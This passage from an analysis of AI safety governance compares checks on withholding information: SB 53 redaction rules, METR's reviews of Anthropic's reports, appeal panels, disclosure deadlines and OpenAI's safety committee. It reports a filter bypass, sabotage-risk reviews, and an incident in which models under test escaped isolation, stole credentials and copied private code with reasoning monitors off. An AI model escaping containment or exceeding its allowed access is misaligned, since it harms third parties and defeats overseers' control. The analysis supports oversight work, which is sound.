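One test is whether the decider passed up a less restrictive safeguard, since someone worried about safety should want the least restrictive measure that works. DeepMind could have released the weights to approved academics from the start, and Nature could have insisted on confidential access for its reviewer. Anthropic said it would not train on the Fable user data it retains for 30 days, but Stratechery observed that it had not adopted a safeguard such as storing the data with a third party. Third-party storage would keep the safety benefit and remove most of the temptation to use the data commercially.

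Less restrictive safeguards can be weaker, though, and outsiders often can't tell by how much. Anthropic used filters so it could release Fable rather than withhold it, and Amazon's researchers found a way past one of them within days. A company may also choose a less restrictive safeguard because it wants the revenue, so choosing one doesn't prove good faith.

A bad result on all three questions would be good evidence that commercial interests influenced a decision, but it would not show that the danger was imaginary. In 2023 OpenAI cited both competition and safety for withholding details of GPT-4, and its chief scientist said that competition mattered more. Outsiders can learn from his admission why the company acted, but they would have to examine the training method itself to judge whether it would help someone build a dangerous model. Similarly, if a leaked memo showed that Anthropic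 had restricted Mythos only to save computing power, Epoch AI's measurements of the model's hacking skill would not change.

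## Checks on the use of the exception

Outsiders can ask when a hold ends, whom it covers and whether a milder measure was available, but they depend on the decider for most of the answers. Lawmakers, governments and companies have tried five ways to limit deciders' freedom to interpret the exception: written reasons, a second reader, appeals, time limits and separate deciders.

### Written reasons

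In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which regulates developers of the most advanced AI models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a report with each new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. The law's text, archived by AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), allows a developer to redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe "the character and justification of the redaction" and keep the full text for five years.

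Telling readers that text has been withheld, and roughly why, is a clear improvement on a promise like the one in OpenAI's Charter. An investigator can later compare the stated reason with the hidden text.

California's law treats trade secrets and public safety as equal grounds for redaction, so a company has less reason to call a commercial secret a danger. But this helps only if readers know which ground applies to each passage, and the law doesn't clearly require a separate reason for each redaction. In its April 2026 risk update on Mythos Preview, written under its own safety policy, Anthropic gave a single explanation. It said it had removed text that would increase the risk of misuse or that was commercially sensitive "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". Readers could not tell which reason applied to which redaction. Anthropic did hold itself to one condition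 that California leaves out, weighing a commercial secret against the public's interest in seeing it.

The rules for state secrets are stricter than California's rules for developers about the reasons for withholding information. President Obama's 2009 order on classification prohibited officials from classifying information to restrain competition or avoid embarrassment, whereas a Californian developer may redact a trade secret to keep it from competitors.

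Developers can also withhold part of their explanation for a redaction, because they need to explain it only as far as "the concerns that justify redaction" allow. Nobody routinely reads the unredacted text that developers keep. The state's attorney general would have to demand it in an investigation, and developers can delete it after five years. An analysis for the California Assembly noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures. Martinez, writing on a law review's blog, finds it unclear which justifications will suffice and how much redaction counts as necessary.

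Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally. These summaries do not reach the public, and the state exempts them from its public records law. From January 2027, the office must publish an anonymised yearly report on serious safety incidents, omitting anything that would compromise a trade secret.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's SB 53. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 let developers redact for public safety, trade secrets, personal privacy and legal confidentiality. It also gave state officials the right to request a nearly unredacted copy of the safety document, which would have filled the gap in California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Its main duties do not take effect until January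 2027.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, signatories give the EU's AI Office their unredacted safety framework and a full report on each model that poses systemic risk. The public gets a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Companies may omit anything that would weaken their safety measures or reveal sensitive commercial information. European officials can therefore check companies' claims better than Californian officials can, but the public has a weaker right to see the documents than in California. The code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it.

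All three sets of rules at least have public terms, unlike the federal framework for reviewing unreleased models.

The clearest evidence on compliance so far concerns what companies promise, not what they redact. OpenAI already had a Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for deciding when a model is safe to release. In May 2026 it published the Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and the EU code. Not For Private Gain, the campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, calls the new framework a watered-down version of the old one. In the old framework, OpenAI commits to working with third parties on evaluations, while in the new one it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input". The new framework also applies largely to models that OpenAI releases, while the old one covers models used inside the company. OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 for breaking the new framework,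 so its weaker commitments there limit its legal exposure without any redactions.

A company can also avoid a duty to publish through its interpretation of when that duty begins. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that Anthropic's policy required it to publish an analysis once outside users had the model, and that some partners had it well before the announcement on 7 April. The post relies on partners' testimonials and on Anthropic's statement that a small set of customers got early research access. Whether the duty applied depends on whether a limited research programme counts as a release, and Anthropic was interpreting its own policy.

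### A second reader

Written reasons for withholding text are much more useful if someone independent has seen that text. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed withheld text for Anthropic since 2025. For its first review, METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. It gathered further evidence in writing and in conversation, and concluded that, on balance, the publicly stated reasons justified the redactions.

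Anthropic blacked out five passages in its next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators read all five and judged them against four criteria. They also saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

This kind of check is limited because an evaluator can compare a redaction with the text underneath, but the redaction rules don't apply when a company leaves out evidence without marking the omission. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI speeding up AI research. It found no specific redactions to assess, but still judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

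METR extended the practice to four companies in the spring with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It told readers that, except where noted, no other redacted information was important to its conclusions. Including such a statement takes a company almost no effort and lets readers know whether the published argument is complete.

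Reviewers who are given access to internal material do not always have the right to publish their findings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report of August 2026, and Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions.

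By then Anthropic had offered METR much more. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced "employee-like access" and said it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six evaluators got company equipment and space in its offices. Anthropic kept the power to make them remove certain sensitive findings.

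#### What METR saw and could not print

The first large test of these terms came in November, when METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's list, quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the evaluators received data on each stage of training and on computing use, scores for internal models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. They estimated that the models' capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They thought AI had probably caused most of the speedup.

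METR could share its main conclusions freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but it disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to keep out confidential material that would help its competitors move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and warned that it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing their contents.

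Mowshowitz points out that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning anything that might stop the acceleration. Readers would most want to check this analysis, because an estimate of today's speed matters much less if the speed is about to level off.

Anthropic's reason for redacting information is both a safety argument and a commercial one. If faster AI research is dangerous, publishing the methods would spread the danger. It would also help Anthropic's rivals catch up. METR's readers can't separate the two reasons. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether important findings depended on it, but it could not overrule a redaction.

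The arrangement still caught a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. From numbers in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

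The public wording was literally accurate, since 1.97 is less than 2. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so Anthropic would have a good defence if anyone brought a case over this sentence. The difference still mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes thresholds for how much AI speeds up AI development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version could not have worked out that this threshold might have been crossed.

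Cotra (2026), a METR staff member writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that METR's judgement is a poor substitute for evidence anyone can examine, and that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Company auditors follow settled methods, but none exist for assessing loss-of-control risk, so two competent evaluators with the same secret data might reach different conclusions. Mowshowitz, who accepted the redactions as necessary to get the assessment at all, supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

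A company can also weaken the check by deciding who reads what, and when. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which was set up to keep the company to its public mission, can request an outside review of the risk reports. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the Trust had not requested one for the August report when that report came out. A company might also not invite back an evaluator who objects too strongly. There is no sign that METR has softened its findings for this reason, and its November reviews seem too critical to have been written to please a client.

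Each additional reader is also another place from which a secret can leak. METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents at the organisation in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for public models and probed its infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. The risk of leaks is a good reason to limit access to a few well-protected readers, but it doesn't justify having none.

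Unlike METR, the auditors planned under the 2026 life-science policy would be able to choose which researchers' declarations to examine.

### Appeal

Unlike a second reader, who can only object, an appeal body can order a release. The best-documented example in the United States is the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), which has heard cases about government secrets since 1996. Someone who wants a classified document first asks the agency that holds it to review the classification, then appeals within the agency, and can finally go to the panel. Its members are senior officials from the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the intelligence community and the National Security Council staff.

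ISCAP publishes its results, which almost no other body that rules on secrecy does. By its running totals from the 2010s, it had released some or all of the withheld material in about seven in ten documents it had ruled on. Its members come from the agencies that keep most of the secrets, and they have no obvious bias towards openness, so at first sight this is strong evidence that officials withhold too much.

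The share of appealed documents that a panel releases can't serve as an error rate for classification as a whole, because requesters choose which documents to appeal and pursue the cases where classification looks weakest. Suppose agencies hold 10,000 classified documents and should have released 1,000 of them, an error rate of 10%. If requesters appeal 60 of those 1,000 and only 30 of the other 9,000, a panel that never makes a mistake will release 60 of the 90, or 67%. The published figure would be nearly seven times the true error rate.

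Other factors distort the figure in both directions. Agencies can release the documents they have the weakest case for withholding at the first or second stage, so the panel sees mostly documents that officials have twice insisted on keeping secret, and its rate could understate the errors made at those earlier stages. Many of the documents are also decades old. Officials may have been right to classify a cable in 1975 but wrong to keep it secret in 2010, in which case a reversal shows that the secrecy lasted too long. A document also counts as partly released whether the panel releases one sentence or forty pages.

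The figure does show that many classification decisions fail when officials from other agencies examine them. The panel's record therefore gives agencies a reason to look again before refusing a request, but a weak one, because few people appeal and the panel takes years over many cases. An agency head can also ask the President to overturn the panel's decision. Requesters have to identify the document they want, so the panel can do nothing about a secret that nobody outside the government suspects exists.

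Nothing like ISCAP exists for AI models, restricted biology or journal papers. An independent biologist who is refused entry to Anthropic's verification scheme cannot appeal to anyone outside the company. The 2026 life-science policy gives a rejected researcher no appeal. Exporters can appeal inside the Commerce Department, and the judges in Daniel Bernstein's encryption case also wanted prompt court review. Any body that decides these requests could publish how many it refuses and how many refusals it later reverses. These figures would have the same selection problem as ISCAP's, but a sudden change in them would be a useful sign of drift.

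### Time limits

Computer security researchers have the most developed custom of withholding information for safety only until a set date. Someone who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and keeps the details secret while the maker prepares a fix. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles such reports, normally publishes after 45 days whether or not a fix exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. If the maker meets that deadline, the team usually waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix. If attackers are already using the flaw, the team allows seven days.

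The limit works because the person who wants to publish the flaw already knows it and sets the deadline, so a maker can't delay publication by doing nothing. In 2019 Project Zero reported that makers had fixed within the deadline about 96% of the flaws it sent them. Some would have been fixed that quickly anyway, and the team has no comparison group to show how many, but makers have clearly been able to meet a 90-day limit in almost all cases.

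Fixed dates can also be too rigid. In January 2015 Google's Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, even though Microsoft had asked it to wait. Microsoft complained that this put customers at risk, and Google, as a competitor, was not a neutral party. A month later the team added a 14-day grace period for software makers with a fix on the way. Because it announced the length and condition of the extension, others could predict when it would apply.

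Holds elsewhere rarely have end dates. Anthropic has set none for the restricted abilities of its Mythos models, Lutnick's June letter applied "until further notice", and NIH's suspensions last until other officials finish their work. The difference is partly reasonable. A software flaw stops being dangerous once people install the fix, but nobody can make a population immune to a new influenza strain in 90 days. Publishing a finding about such a strain automatically on a fixed date would be reckless.

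State secrecy offers a better model for such cases. Under the 2009 order on classification, officials had to set a date or event for ending the secrecy, with ten years as the usual default if they could not choose one. Most records with historical value lost their protection automatically after 25 years unless an agency obtained an exemption. The order allowed long exemptions for the most sensitive material, such as the identities of human spies, so an agency could keep a dangerous secret past the deadline if it acted to do so.

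A review date on a hold restrains the decider only if the hold lapses, or the decision passes to someone else, when the decider does nothing. OpenAI promised in its Preparedness Framework to review the document for sufficiency at least once a year. According to Not For Private Gain, the company last updated it in April 2025, and by September 2026 the text still described the corporate structure from before the restructuring. OpenAI may have reviewed it and decided to change nothing, but missing the date would have had no consequences for the company. By contrast, missed deadlines for setting up the life-science review body keep projects frozen.

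Whoever decides to withhold information can still get around an expiry date by repeating the same justification at each renewal. Requiring new evidence for each renewal and publishing the number of renewals would both make that harder. California has a similar rule for safety frameworks, though not for redactions. Large developers must review their frameworks every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change.

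### A separate decider

Unlike the other checks, which leave the original decision-maker in place, OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring gave part of the decision to people with a different legal duty. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, whose directors owe their loyalty to its charitable mission. The committee's chair may not sit on the board of the company that sells the models. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) quotes the agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, under which the committee can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.

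The campaigners had opposed the restructuring, but they considered this power the most important change from OpenAI's original plan. They also saw three weaknesses in it. Its full extent was either undefined or set out in unpublished documents. All the non-profit's directors except the chair also sat on the company's board. And the non-profit would receive extra shares if the company's value rose at least tenfold within 15 years, which gave it a financial reason to prefer speed.

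The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. He said nobody at the company had pushed back. His account is the best available evidence that a separate decision-maker can slow a commercial release, although OpenAI has not disclosed which models he meant, why the committee intervened or how long the delays lasted.

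The harder test came that summer, when OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 AI agents took part, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible. Its staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on the tests involved.

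In its September 2026 report, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether OpenAI had told the committee about earlier escapes. It found no public sign that the non-profit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, so the work appeared to fall on part-time board members. The agreement required at least one more director to serve only on the non-profit's board by late October 2026, but the two directors added in July joined both boards. Both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

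The incident also shows that a separate decider who learns of problems from the company can act only as fast as the company reports them, however well staffed the decider is. The models did the damage during testing, before there was any release to halt. The committee's remit includes reviewing safety practices in model development, so it could have asked about the test environment, but only if it knew it had a reason to.

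OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation into the incident. In August it promised new safeguards and an updated Preparedness Framework, and it slowed its training in the meantime. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the non-profit is a "grantmaking organization". That is an odd description of a body with the power to stop his company's releases, though he was answering a question about research staff and was not admitting that nobody helps the committee.

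Even the critics rate OpenAI compliant on the committee's authority to halt releases, but "potentially noncompliant" on giving the non-profit enough resources and on putting the mission first in safety decisions. According to the public record, the arrangement has worked when models came up for scheduled review, but outsiders do not know whether it has worked when problems arose between reviews.

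### Which checks each setting has

Many of the checks that exist protect against releasing too much. OpenAI's committee can delay a model, and the planned biology auditors will look for dangerous projects that researchers failed to declare. Someone who thinks too much is being withheld usually has to persuade whoever made the decision.

| Check | AI releases | Federally funded life science | Journals | Export licensing |
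|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | For redactions in safety documents under SB 53; none required for withholding a model | Researchers must justify borderline projects in writing | None required; editors sometimes publish an editorial | None in the June 2026 letter to Anthropic |
| Second reader | METR, on terms the company agrees | Independent review body with audits, not yet running | Peer reviewers, and sometimes a biosecurity committee | Other departments on ordinary applications; no formal agreement needed for is-informed letters |
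| Appeal | None for people refused access | None in the 2026 policy | None, but authors can try another journal | Within the Commerce Department; very limited access to courts |
| Time limit | None on most holds | Target dates for reviews, none for the ban or suspensions | None by rule; the botulinum authors set a condition of their own | Deadlines for deciding applications, none for the licence requirement |
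| Separate decider | OpenAI's committee can stop a release but not order one | The review body advises and the funding agency decides | IBBIS controls access to data from one paper | None; BIS writes the rules and applies them |
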